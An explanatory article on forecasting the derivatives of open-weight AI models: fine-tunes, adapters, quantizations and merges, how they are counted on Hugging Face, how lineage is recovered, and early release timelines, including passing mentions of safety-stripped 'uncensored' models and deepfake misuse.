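# Forecasting from the derivatives of open AI models

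## Derivative models and what forecasters want from them

A derivative model is a published AI model made by changing, compressing or combining the weights of one or more earlier models. Derivatives became popular with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights went online in August 2022, and spread to language models the next year after Meta released LLaMA. Most derivatives come from people with no connection to the original developer. The developer cannot choose what these people build and can do little to undo it, so forecasting what a new release will lead to means forecasting what they will make.

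Weights are the numbers inside a neural network. Software produces a word or a patch of an image by multiplying its input by large tables of these numbers, layer after layer. In training, the developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on a body of data. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

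When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. A company that keeps its weights private offers the model through a chatbot or a paid connection to its servers, so it can monitor how people use the model, change the model or switch it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it, and can train it further.

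A model published in this way is an open-weight model, whatever its licence. "Open source" is a stricter term, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The lack of training data matters less for derivatives than one might expect, because fine-tuning or compressing a model requires its weights but not its original data.

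### Ways of making a derivative

**Fine-tunes.** A fine-tune is a derivative made by training the parent (also called the base model) further on new data, such as medical questions or drawings in one style. A full fine-tune can change every weight, though most change only slightly. The new dataset can be modest in size, but training takes a lot of memory. The usual method stores several extra numbers for each weight, about 16 bytes per weight in all, so a 7-billion-weight model needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any data. Training it therefore requires several data-centre chips, while one good gaming card is enough to run it.

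An **adapter** is a small file of added weights that a user loads on top of the parent model. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix W in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is 16,777,216 entries. A LoRA freezes all of them and trains two thin matrices instead, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096). For an input x, the original layer computes Wx and the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, usually with a scaling constant on the second term.

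The product BA is as large as W, so it can change every entry. But the adapter file holds only B and A, which together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, or 1/128 (0.78%) of the number in W. The adapter's rank, 16, limits the change to combinations of 16 patterns. That is enough for many purposes, such as a drawing style or a tone of voice. A higher rank allows richer changes, but the file grows in proportion.

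The frozen weights need none of the extra training numbers, so a hobbyist can train an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model on a single consumer graphics card. A user can swap dozens of adapters in and out of one copy of the parent. The maker can also add BA to W permanently and upload the sum. That upload is as large as the parent and looks like an ordinary fine-tune, which is one reason counts of derivatives by type are rough.

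A **quantization** is a copy of a model at lower numerical precision. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. A simple 4-bit scheme might pick a step size of 0.1 and store the weights as whole numbers of steps, giving 1, −7, 3 and 0. When the model loads, the software multiplies these by the step size and gets 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. Most weights end up slightly wrong, but the file is about a quarter of its 16-bit size, so the 14-gigabyte model shrinks to roughly 3.5 gigabytes plus the stored step sizes. The simple methods need no training and finish in minutes or hours. People quantize a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, without meaning to change its behaviour.

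Quantizations matter more to a model's reach than that modest purpose suggests. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included a new language model called flint with about 14,000 downloads. A quantized copy from a different account, Unsloth, had 178,000. Raw download counts are noisy, but a gap of more than twelve to one suggests that many users never downloaded the original files.

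A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. The simplest method is to average them, so a weight that is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25 in the merge. This works only if the models have the same shape, and it works best when they are fine-tunes of one parent, because their weights are then still close together. Merging takes so little computation that an ordinary computer can do it without a graphics card. The quality of a merge is hard to predict, so hobbyists tend to make many and keep the ones that test well.

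Merges also complicate the record of model families. A model family is a base model and all its recorded derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws these families as trees running from parent to child. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations, nearly all of them descended from two of the base model's eighteen children. A merge has two or more parents, so a family that contains one is no longer a tree, and the same model can belong to two families.

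One model can undergo several of these operations. A model on the same October trending list was named Qwen-Image-2.1-Uncensored-Quantized, which suggests at least two alterations of an Alibaba image model. "Uncensored" is the usual label for a safety-stripped model, meaning a derivative altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Uploaders can do this with fine-tuning, an adapter, or a direct edit to the weights, which they call "abliteration". Four of the thirty models on the list carried one of these two labels.

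### What does not count as a derivative

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It passes on behaviour but not weights, so it also works on closed models whose outputs people can collect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Their weights derive from Qwen and Llama, but much of their behaviour comes from R1, and they carry the DeepSeek name. A forecaster counting R1's derivatives will therefore include them if counting by name but not if tracing weights.

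On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, a fork is a copy of someone's repository, or project folder. For an AI project, this usually means copying the programs that train or run the model. A thousand people may fork a repository to read or fix the code without any of them making a new model.

Redistribution means re-uploading an existing model under another account or on another site. The re-upload is a derivative only if the uploader changes the model first, for example by quantizing it. But an exact copy still matters for questions about whether a model remains available.

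### Where derivatives appear

Most of the public record is on two websites. Hugging Face is the larger and more general one. *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a GitHub-like platform where researchers share models and training datasets. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it. An analyst quoted in the article expects Nvidia to see which models are gaining popularity "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news". Outside forecasters work from the coarser public counts.

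Reynolds published Hugging Face's latest survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarised its figures in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). According to that summary, the platform hosts more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small hosted applications). More than 170,000 of the models derive from Qwen. Users created about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.

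Models make up less than half of that last number, and the rest is datasets, Spaces and uploads that have since been deleted. The total number of models rose from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million at the end of July, according to an account of Hugging Face's summer survey in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By 28 October it was 3,192,960. Net growth over the whole period was 75,000 to 80,000 models a month. In September, software labeled as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网.

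Few of these models get used, but the published figures differ widely. Hugging Face (2026) put the share of models with under 200 downloads at about half in its spring survey and at 85.6% in its summer survey. New uploads alone cannot explain the increase. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads among 1.88 million in 2025, and even if every model added since then had fewer than 200, the share below that threshold would be about 71%. Hugging Face must have counted downloads differently in the two surveys.

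The spring survey also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for 2,875 models, the combined top 200 from each of 265 weeks. The survey draws on their work elsewhere, so its figure of 200 is probably a mistake. Downloads are very concentrated either way, but a forecaster who used the figure of 200 would overstate the concentration more than tenfold.

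Civitai, the other main site, specialises in image generation. Its users share adapters and full models alongside galleries of pictures made with them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a 2025 study, describes Civitai as the most active platform for open text-to-image models and draws on more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from it. The study found many models that imitate real people, which people can use to make sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face's survey does not cover Civitai, so a count from one site can miss many of an image model's derivatives.

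Intermediaries now quantize, adapt and repackage the original developers' models for users. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one account, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of downloads, while DeepSeek's own account drew 9.6%. Lmstudio-community posts copies of other developers' models, converted for a desktop application. Forecasting derivatives therefore depends in good part on predicting what a few such accounts will do, and their behavior is fairly predictable.

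### The questions a forecaster brings

A developer deciding whether to publish a model, or an official deciding whether to worry about one, will want to know roughly the following.

- **How soon will derivatives appear?** The answer differs by type, since a quantization can follow within hours and a good fine-tune needs data. On the October trending list a DeepSeek model bore the date 17 October in its name, and someone had posted an "uncensored" version by about the 18th.
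- **How many will there be?** This needs a date and a counting rule. "At least 100 models on Hugging Face will list this one as their base within 30 days" is a question that a forecaster can later score. "The community will embrace it" is not.
- **Which models will people build on?** Most releases attract little interest, so a forecast that starts from the average famous model will run high.
- **What will the derivatives be able to do?** A developer tests the model it releases. Someone downstream may add a language, a skill or a person's likeness that those tests never covered.
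- **How will people misuse them?** The cases with the longest record are safety-stripped language models and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images or video of a real person made or shared without consent.
- **Does removal work?** A site can delete its own copy but not the copies on users' drives. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Other image sites exist too, and TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* describes one with virtually identical features.

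The answers depend on one another. A very large model may get many quantizations but few fine-tunes, because few people can afford to train it, and having few fine-tunes limits what new abilities appear in its derivatives.

### Past releases as a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, the frequency with which an event happened before. Suppose the question is whether a quantized copy of a new language model will appear within two days. The forecaster lists twenty earlier releases of similar size and standing and finds that a copy appeared within two days for eighteen of them, a base rate of 90%. With so few cases, forecasters often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 19 out of 22, or 86%. The forecaster then adjusts for anything unusual about the new model, such as a file format that the conversion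 tools do not yet support.

Past releases suit this approach because the process repeats. Each time, people upload files to the same few sites, and many of the same people work on them with the same tools. The sites also keep dated records. Hugging Face has logged each model's creation time since 2 March 2022, a few months before Stable Diffusion was released. Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth curves in the ten largest families. They also found that changes from parent to child tend to go in consistent directions, such as towards more permissive licences and English-only support. They measured those changes in labels and documentation, so the models' capabilities may not follow the same pattern.

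Choosing a reference class is hard. A wide class has more cases but mixes dissimilar releases, while a narrow one may contain only three, all from the same company. Three Qwen releases, for example, are not independent trials, because much of what made the first one popular carried over to the others. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA come to mind easily because so many people built on them, but a class made up of such cases leaves out the releases that nobody built on.

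Drift is another problem for forecasters. The largest open models of early 2026 reached 2.78 trillion weights, according to 华尔街见闻. Even at 4 bits per weight, such a model fills about 1.4 terabytes, some 400 times as much as the 7-billion-weight model that a hobbyist can adapt at home. The record of 2023 is a poor guide to how many people will fine-tune a model of that size, though it is a much better guide for the small models that developers often release alongside the largest ones.

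## Counting and classifying a model's derivatives

Calculating a base rate for derivatives requires a count, and counts vary a good deal depending on who makes them. In August 2026 Hugging Face credited Alibaba's Qwen models with 151,448 derivatives, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Gaps like this come from choices a forecaster makes, sometimes without noticing, when reading the tags that link models to their parents, building a family graph, removing copies and spam, sorting the rest by type, and dating each entry.

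### Reading the tags and building the graph

Every model on Hugging Face has a metadata record, a short structured text that programs can fetch. It gives the model's name, creation time, downloads and licence, plus a list of tags. A tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" ends with the name of the parent, and similar tags exist for adapters, quantizations and merges. The uploader names the parent in the model card, the model's documentation page. If the uploader doesn't state the type of derivative, the site infers it from the files, and nobody checks the result.

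Laufer and colleagues collected these records for all 1.86 million models on the site in 2025. The site returns at most 1,000 models at a time, so they paged through the full list and then fetched the model cards one by one. Without the cards, the records take up about 500 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Someone studying a single release needs far fewer records. They can collect the models whose records list that release as the parent, then the models derived from those, and so on until they find no new ones.

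The count on a model's own page covers only direct children, so it misses later generations. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, and 40,922 chains in which someone had fine-tuned a fine-tune. Each model in their graph has at most one parent, so roughly 21% of the fine-tunes (40,922 of 191,072) descend from another fine-tune and are missed by a count of direct children. The share can be much higher in a single family, such as IBM's Granite 3.1, where such a count misses 128 of the 146 derivatives. A few lineages run to nearly 40 generations, although most large families are wide and shallow.

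The forecaster also has to decide where a family begins. Laufer and colleagues treat each size of a model as its own base, so the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights start separate families. Company totals combine these families. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, so their 151,448 derivatives average fewer than 330 per model, and they are spread very unevenly. The Qwen total is therefore a poor starting point for a forecast about one Qwen release.

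Merges need their own counting rule because adding up family totals counts them twice. A merge of a Llama fine-tune and a Mistral fine-tune also connects the two families' graphs, so a program that collects everything connected to the Llama model will also collect the whole Mistral family. Following links only from parent to child prevents this. Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives, but they expect that nearly all models could be connected in a single graph if merging becomes more popular.

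### Removing copies and spam

Hugging Face publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, for each large file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Near-copies take more judgement. One person may upload twelve saved stages of a single training run, and ten accounts may each quantize the same model in the same way. All of these uploads matter when measuring availability, but a count of people who made something new should include the twelve stages only once and perhaps leave out the ten quantizations.

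*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open language models, has the best-documented filters. It counts a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads, its tag names a parent on the report's list of about 1,500 prominent language models, and it is not a re-upload in GGUF or MLX, two file formats for running models on one's own computer. Popular small models attract many such re-uploads, which would inflate a measure meant to capture fine-tuning.

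Suppose a model has 100 tagged derivatives, of which 55 are GGUF or MLX copies. Of the other 45, 20 have five downloads or fewer. The raw count is 100, while the ATOM count, which excludes both groups, is 25. The ATOM count is a better guide to how many people trained the model further and produced something others wanted. It is the wrong number for judging how easily people can run the model at home, because they would use the 55 copies it excludes.

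A threshold on lifetime downloads also undercounts new uploads. A fine-tune uploaded yesterday may have two downloads today and forty next month, so the count for the latest month in any filtered series starts low and rises later. For a question with a 30-day deadline, it is fairer to apply the threshold to every derivative at the same age.

The five-download filter catches only careless spam. Hugging Face registers a download for any web request to a model's files, so six requests from a script are enough to pass. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric" and gives that noise as the reason for the threshold. In June 2024 a burst of spam passed the filter and caused a spike in recorded new derivatives. Lambert and Brand flag the spike, yet they also date Qwen's lead as a base for new derivatives to "as early as June 2024". In their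 data, Meta's share peaks two months later, so the June date is probably partly due to the spam.

### Sorting by type and dating each entry

An analyst can first use the tags to sort derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges, then check the result against file sizes, since adapters and quantizations are much smaller than their parents. For their most detailed work, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators rather than rely on the tags. The annotators labeled the 2,875 models in a sample of the most downloaded, including what each derived from. For the wider population, Longpre and colleagues estimated the number of weights from file sizes, which raised the share of models with a known count from 23.6% to 98%.

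Published figures on the mix of derivative types are partial. In their study of licences, Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent–child pairs, far more than their 191,072 fine-tuning links. The difference suggests that at least two in five recorded links were adapters, quantizations or merges, with merges the smallest group. The mix also varies between families. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations. The model with the most children on the site was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, and people who customise image models mostly share adapters. Longpre and colleagues also found that the use of quantization among downloaded models grew fivefold over the years they studied, while the use of adapters and similar low-compute fine-tuning methods grew 1.4-fold. Forecasters would do better to project each type separately than to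 apply one average mix to every release.

A model's date comes from the creation time in its record. Every model created before the site began logging creation times is dated 2 March 2022, so a graph of new models over time has a false jump there. This distorts growth curves for older models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, but not for later ones. Two smaller problems affect recent models. An uploader can create a private repository and make it public weeks later, so the logged date may precede the release. The site also lists only models that still exist, so a count made today for 2024 omits any deleted since. Lambert and Brand's program has recorded every public model's downloads and other metadata daily since July 2025, and a forecaster who expects to score a question later should likewise save a copy of the relevant list.

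### What changes between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also used the links they counted to study how derivatives differ from their parents. They turned each model's metadata into a list of term frequencies, giving rare terms more weight, and measured the overlap between pairs of models. They kept only fine-tuning links, since adapters and quantizations seldom have derivatives of their own. Popular models have too many children for comparing every pair to be practical (500 children make 124,750 pairs of siblings), so the researchers drew weighted samples.

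Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, two siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the reverse. If each child differed from its parent on a random 10% of traits, it would match the parent on 90%, but two siblings would match on only about 81%, because their changes would be independent. For siblings to be closer, their traits must be changing in the same direction.

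Some of this pattern may come from the method. Two siblings share at least one term that their parent lacks, because both carry a tag that names the parent. The pattern also appeared when Laufer and colleagues compared the text of the model cards, but cards often name the parent too. Their results for single traits are better evidence of a common direction.

Licences changed in 15% of parent–child pairs. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences to best fit the direction of these changes, and the ordering accounts for 84% of them. Models tend to move from the licences that Google and Meta wrote for Gemma and Llama, which restrict how people may use the models, towards permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and "copyleft" ones that require derivatives to stay open. Many of these changes may breach the parent's terms. Gemma's licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes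 on a derivative to include the same agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, since an uploader who picks a familiar licence from a menu will often pick Apache 2.0. Either way, a derivative's licence is weak evidence of what its maker was allowed to do, and filtering a count by licence will misclassify many models.

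Parent models with many derivatives tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually English. A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean the fine-tune supports fewer languages, since one that lists only English may still answer in German.

A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's, on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only on fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that the training software adds them. This helps with counting, because common training tools fill in the parent's name automatically. But generated cards contain little information about the training data or the model's purpose, so classifying derivatives by purpose often requires downloading and trying them.

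The stated task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering, roughly from general text processing, through translation and text generation, to classification. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this ordering retraces the stages of machine-learning development.

### The accounts between developer and user

Counting repositories gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a file that a million people use. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of all downloads. Weighting derivatives by downloads corrects for this equal weighting and makes intermediaries more visible.

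The lmstudio-community account led the ranking by Longpre and colleagues. The comfy account, which repackages image and video models for the program ComfyUI, had 5.4% of downloads, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, had 2.6%. Together the three had 24.4%, compared with 14.2% for the official accounts of DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Two makers of artistic adapters known for their image styles, strangerzonehf and alvdansen, also ranked high, with 6.5% between them.

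Raw downloads would have given a different ranking, because software fetches many models without anyone using them. For example, the program vLLM downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model, whenever its developers run automatic tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted one download per user per day and, for this ranking, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The one-year window excludes downloads of old models by forgotten scripts, but it also excludes downloads by people who still use those models on purpose, so it is better suited to studying new releases than lasting influence.

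Longpre and colleagues also had to decide whom to credit for each download. A download of a quantized Qwen model from lmstudio-community can count for the intermediary or for Alibaba, and they use both rules in different analyses. A forecaster can credit the intermediary to see whose conversions people rely on, or credit the base model to see how far a developer's release has spread.

The same ambiguity affects counts of derivatives. Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized copies ready for further training, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August survey, behind Qwen and Google. Many of those derivatives start from Unsloth's copies of Qwen models. Their tags may name only Unsloth, so a search for Qwen's direct children would miss them unless it followed the whole chain.

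### Competing totals for Qwen

Five totals published for Qwen in 2026 show how much the counting rules matter. Two come from Hugging Face's spring survey. The August survey, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gave 151,448. Alibaba made its own claim the next day in an emailed statement, reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The latest total comes from the November survey, as reported by 凤凰网.

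| Published | Who counted | Total | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | over 113,000 | derivatives of Qwen |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | over 200,000 | every model that tags Qwen |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face | 151,448 | derivatives on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | over 300,000 | no rule stated |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face | over 170,000 | derivatives of Qwen |

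A forecaster can reasonably treat Hugging Face's three narrower totals as one series, because they are consistent with one another. The August survey reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that pace, going from 113,000 to 151,448 takes six to seven months, so the 113,000 published in March probably dates from around the start of the year. The rise from 151,448 to 170,000 is about 200 a day if the November data end in October, as that survey's figure for new repositories does.

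Alibaba's total is about twice as high, plausibly because it includes other websites, uses a looser rule for counting derivatives, or both. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives the 300,000 alongside the number "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that the total includes other websites, and Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope. As for a looser rule, counting every model that tags Qwen gave about 1.8 times the narrow total in March. The same ratio in August would give about 268,000, close to Alibaba's figure, without including any other website.

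The looser rule may be as good as the narrow one, because it counts real derivatives whose makers never filled in the parent. It also counts models that carry a Qwen tag because they use Qwen's architecture, a few of which may have been trained from scratch. The two counts differed by about 87,000 models in March, which is roughly the most tagged derivatives without a listed parent that the narrow count could have missed on Hugging Face. A forecasting question should state its rule, because "Qwen will pass 200,000 derivatives by March" had already happened or was a year away, depending on which row of the table is used.

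### Traps in the record

Most errors leave a visible sign if one plots the data before using it.

| Trap | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parent tag | Names or architecture tags point to a base model, but no link exists | Search by name and architecture, then check a sample by hand |
| False parent tag | The files have the wrong shape for the stated parent, or the child predates it | Compare layer sizes and dates |
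| Backfilled dates | Thousands of models share the date 2 March 2022 | Drop them from any growth curve |
| Spam | Many similar names from few accounts within days, as in June 2024 | Cap the count per account, and report totals with and without the month |
| Automated downloads | A small old model has steady, very high downloads and little discussion | Limit downloads to a model's first year |
| Private derivatives | No sign in the record | State that the count covers public uploads only |

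Private derivatives are the hardest to count. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on its own documents has no reason to upload the result. Lambert and Brand point out that the company's use of the parent may register as one download, even if it then copies the model to a thousand machines. Public counts therefore measure activity by hobbyists, researchers and companies that want attention better than they measure commercial use. They may also understate misuse, since someone who trains a model for fraud has good reason to keep it off a public site.

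### Recovering parentage when the tags are missing

A model's weights usually reveal its parent. A fine-tune's weights stay close to its parent's. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and similar data. If a weight is 0.500 in the parent, it might be 0.501 in the fine-tune and −0.130 in an unrelated model, and over billions of weights the difference is unmistakable.

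To recover a whole family, a researcher measures the distance between every pair of models and finds the set of links that connects them all with the smallest total distance. Suppose the distance from A to B is 2.0, from B to C 1.5, and from A to C 2.5. The shortest set of links is A–B and B–C. If A is known to be the base model, the order is A, B, C. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) used a method of this kind as a reference, and the method found every link in all 25 test trees. The conditions were easy because the trees had seven or nine models each, the researchers had made every fine-tune themselves, and no intermediate model was missing.

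Comparing a derivative's weights with its parent's also helps to classify it. If a supposed full fine-tune differs from its parent in each layer by a matrix of low rank, such as 16, apart from rounding, its maker almost certainly trained a LoRA and merged it into the parent's weights. In a quantization, each weight differs from the parent's by no more than about half a rounding step.

Ogawa and colleagues' main contribution is a method for finding the parents of models whose weights an investigator cannot inspect, such as one that runs on a company's server. The method needs only the probability that each model assigns to given answers. Training on a task raises those probabilities for that task's examples, and later descendants keep much of the gain. So a child should clearly beat its true parent on the task it was last trained on and match it on the others. The score for a candidate parent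 is the child's largest gain on any task, minus the larger of its second-largest gain and its worst loss. If the child gains 0.80 on translation, 0.02 on mathematics and 0.01 on summaries over one candidate, the score is 0.78. The child might gain 0.80 on translation and 0.60 on mathematics over a grandparent, for a score of only 0.20. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

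When Ogawa and colleagues tested this method with the actual training examples, it named the right parent 74% of the time. With fresh examples of the same kind, accuracy fell to 55.8%. Random guessing would get about 17% in a seven-model tree, and a simpler method that compares only the models' outputs got 62% with the training examples and 50.7% with fresh ones. A second version of their method got 83.7% with the training examples but 50% with fresh ones. These results all assume that the investigator knows the base model and the full list of training tasks, that no model in the chain is missing, and that nobody has merged any of the models. An outsider seldom has the training examples, so the lower figures are the realistic ones, and they are too low for a census. They may still be high enough to justify a closer look at a single suspicious model.

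*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for disputes over model ownership, including false claims to be a model's parent. The test adds the difference between the parent's and child's weights (θ_P − θ_C) to the parent's starting weights (θ_0), producing a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the claim is true, the parent's responses to a set of test inputs should roughly equal the child's plus the third model's, once all are converted to comparable vectors. Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, even when someone had tried to hide the lineage. But they prove only that a true child must pass, so a failure is stronger evidence against a claim than a pass is for it. The test also relies on a trusted authority to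 hold the starting weights and test inputs, so it is better suited to legal disputes than to forecasting, which would require sorting three million models.

A sample is usually enough for counting derivatives. Suppose 10,000 models have the same layer sizes as a base model and name no parent. A forecaster downloads 200 of them at random, converts any quantized files back to ordinary numbers, compares the weights with the base model's, and finds 60 close matches. An estimated 30% of the 10,000 models are therefore derivatives, give or take about six percentage points, which adds roughly 2,400 to 3,600 models to the count.

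## Estimating how soon derivatives appear

How soon people build on a model depends mostly on conditions that a forecaster can check on release day, such as the model's size and whether existing software can run it. To measure past delays, a forecaster has to choose a date for the model's release and one for the derivative's. The model's date can be the day it was announced, the day outsiders could first download the weights, or the day it leaked. The derivative's date can be the day its makers announced it or the day others could use it. The choice rarely matters now, but in early 2023 these dates could be days or weeks apart.

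### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. The model ran on a gaming card with under 10 gigabytes of memory, so hobbyists could start at once. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model a particular subject, to September 2022. A user collects three to five pictures of a person, pet or object, pairs them with an invented word, and trains the model until that word produces the subject. The method works just as well on a stranger's photographs, which is how people came to use it for sexual deepfakes. Google researchers had designed DreamBooth for one of the company's closed models, and outside programmers adapted it to Stable Diffusion within weeks. By the end of 2022 hobbyists were also averaging the weights of fine-tuned image models, though there is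 no reliable date for the first merged upload.

Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, which let anyone download them.

Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the leak. The program converts LLaMA's weights to 4 bits and runs the model on a laptop's CPU. At first people converted their own copies, so 10 March marks when quantizing LLaMA became easy rather than when someone uploaded a particular quantized copy.

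A Stanford team announced Alpaca on 13 March. The team had paid OpenAI just under $500 for one of its models to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Training the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost under $100. Vicuna followed on 30 March from LMSYS, a group of university researchers. It was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and LMSYS put the training cost of the 13-billion-weight version at around $300.

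These sums cover only the successful training run and, for Alpaca, the data. They leave out salaries, failed attempts and the far larger cost of the parent model. Training Alpaca took 24 chip-hours, while Meta had used 82,432, about 3,400 times as many, to train the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

Stanford did not publish Alpaca's weights with the announcement, because Meta's licence restricted sharing. An independent programmer released a LoRA trained on the Stanford data the same week. The first announced fine-tune therefore came ten days after the leak, and the first that anyone could download came slightly later. Stanford was also the kind of applicant that Meta approved, so it may have had Meta's weights before the leak, and ten days may understate how long the work took.

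Retrospective lists can add errors. "We Have No Moat", a Google employee's memo that the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May 2023, includes a much-cited timeline of these weeks. It dates Vicuna to 19 March, eleven days before the announcement, so a forecaster who relied on it would record a delay of 16 days from the leak instead of 27.

### Llama 2, Mistral 7B and gpt-oss

Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. TheBloke, then the best-known publisher of quantizations, posted copies of the smaller versions within about a day. On 21 July Stability AI announced FreeWilly2, a fine-tune of the largest version, which has 70 billion weights. The company announced a fine-tune of the original LLaMA alongside it, trained on the same 600,000 examples, so it had its data ready when Llama 2 appeared.

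The French company Mistral published Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023. TheBloke again uploaded quantized copies within about a day. Mistral released its own chat version with the base model, and the first widely used outside fine-tune, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, appeared within about a week.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion weights. The company stored most of the weights at roughly 4 bits, prepared the main programs for running models at home to support gpt-oss before the launch, and helped publish fine-tuning instructions on the same day. Converted copies for llama.cpp were available within hours. By mid-August the researcher Jack Morris had used a small LoRA to turn the 20-billion-weight version back into something like a base model, which has not been trained for chat. Other fine-tunes probably appeared before his.

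### DeepSeek-R1's first two weeks

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (Praas, 2025, *Many new top AI makers on HuggingFace in 2025*). R1's early growth is unusually well documented because fdaudens, a Hugging Face user who built a public dashboard of DeepSeek downloads, kept posting totals.

| Days after release | Community models | Their downloads | Downloads of DeepSeek's originals |
|---|---|---|---|
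| 7 | over 550 | 2.5 million | 540,000 |
| about 8 | over 600 | 3.2 million | about 800,000 |
| about 9 | 700 | over 4 million | about 1 million |
| 13 | over 800 | over 6 million | 2 million |

The dates of the middle two rows follow from the posts. In one, fdaudens puts total downloads at 4 million, 30% more than the day before, which fits the 3.04 million in the seven-day post. The next post gives a further 30% increase. The last total is from 2 February.

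People published about 79 derivatives a day in the first week. From day 9 to day 13 the pace was probably closer to 25 a day, and it can't have exceeded 50 even if the count of "800+" meant 899. The share of downloads going to DeepSeek's original models rose from 18% to 25% over the same period. Publication of new derivatives had therefore peaked within two weeks, while interest in the originals was still growing.

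The total of 550 derivatives in a week covers eight original models, and most people could not run the main one, which has 671 billion weights. Six of the eight were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. A quantized copy of one of these, with 32 billion weights, accounted for 1 million of the first week's 2.5 million downloads. A forecast that uses the total as the precedent for a very large model released by itself will be far too high.

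Other work followed R1 without using its weights, so these totals don't include it. Eight days after the release, SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported on Open-R1, an attempt to rebuild the model with all its components public. Interconnects listed a dataset of 17,000 R1 answers to coding and mathematics problems. It called this the first meaningful public dataset for distilling the model and predicted that many more would follow.

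### Releases of 2026

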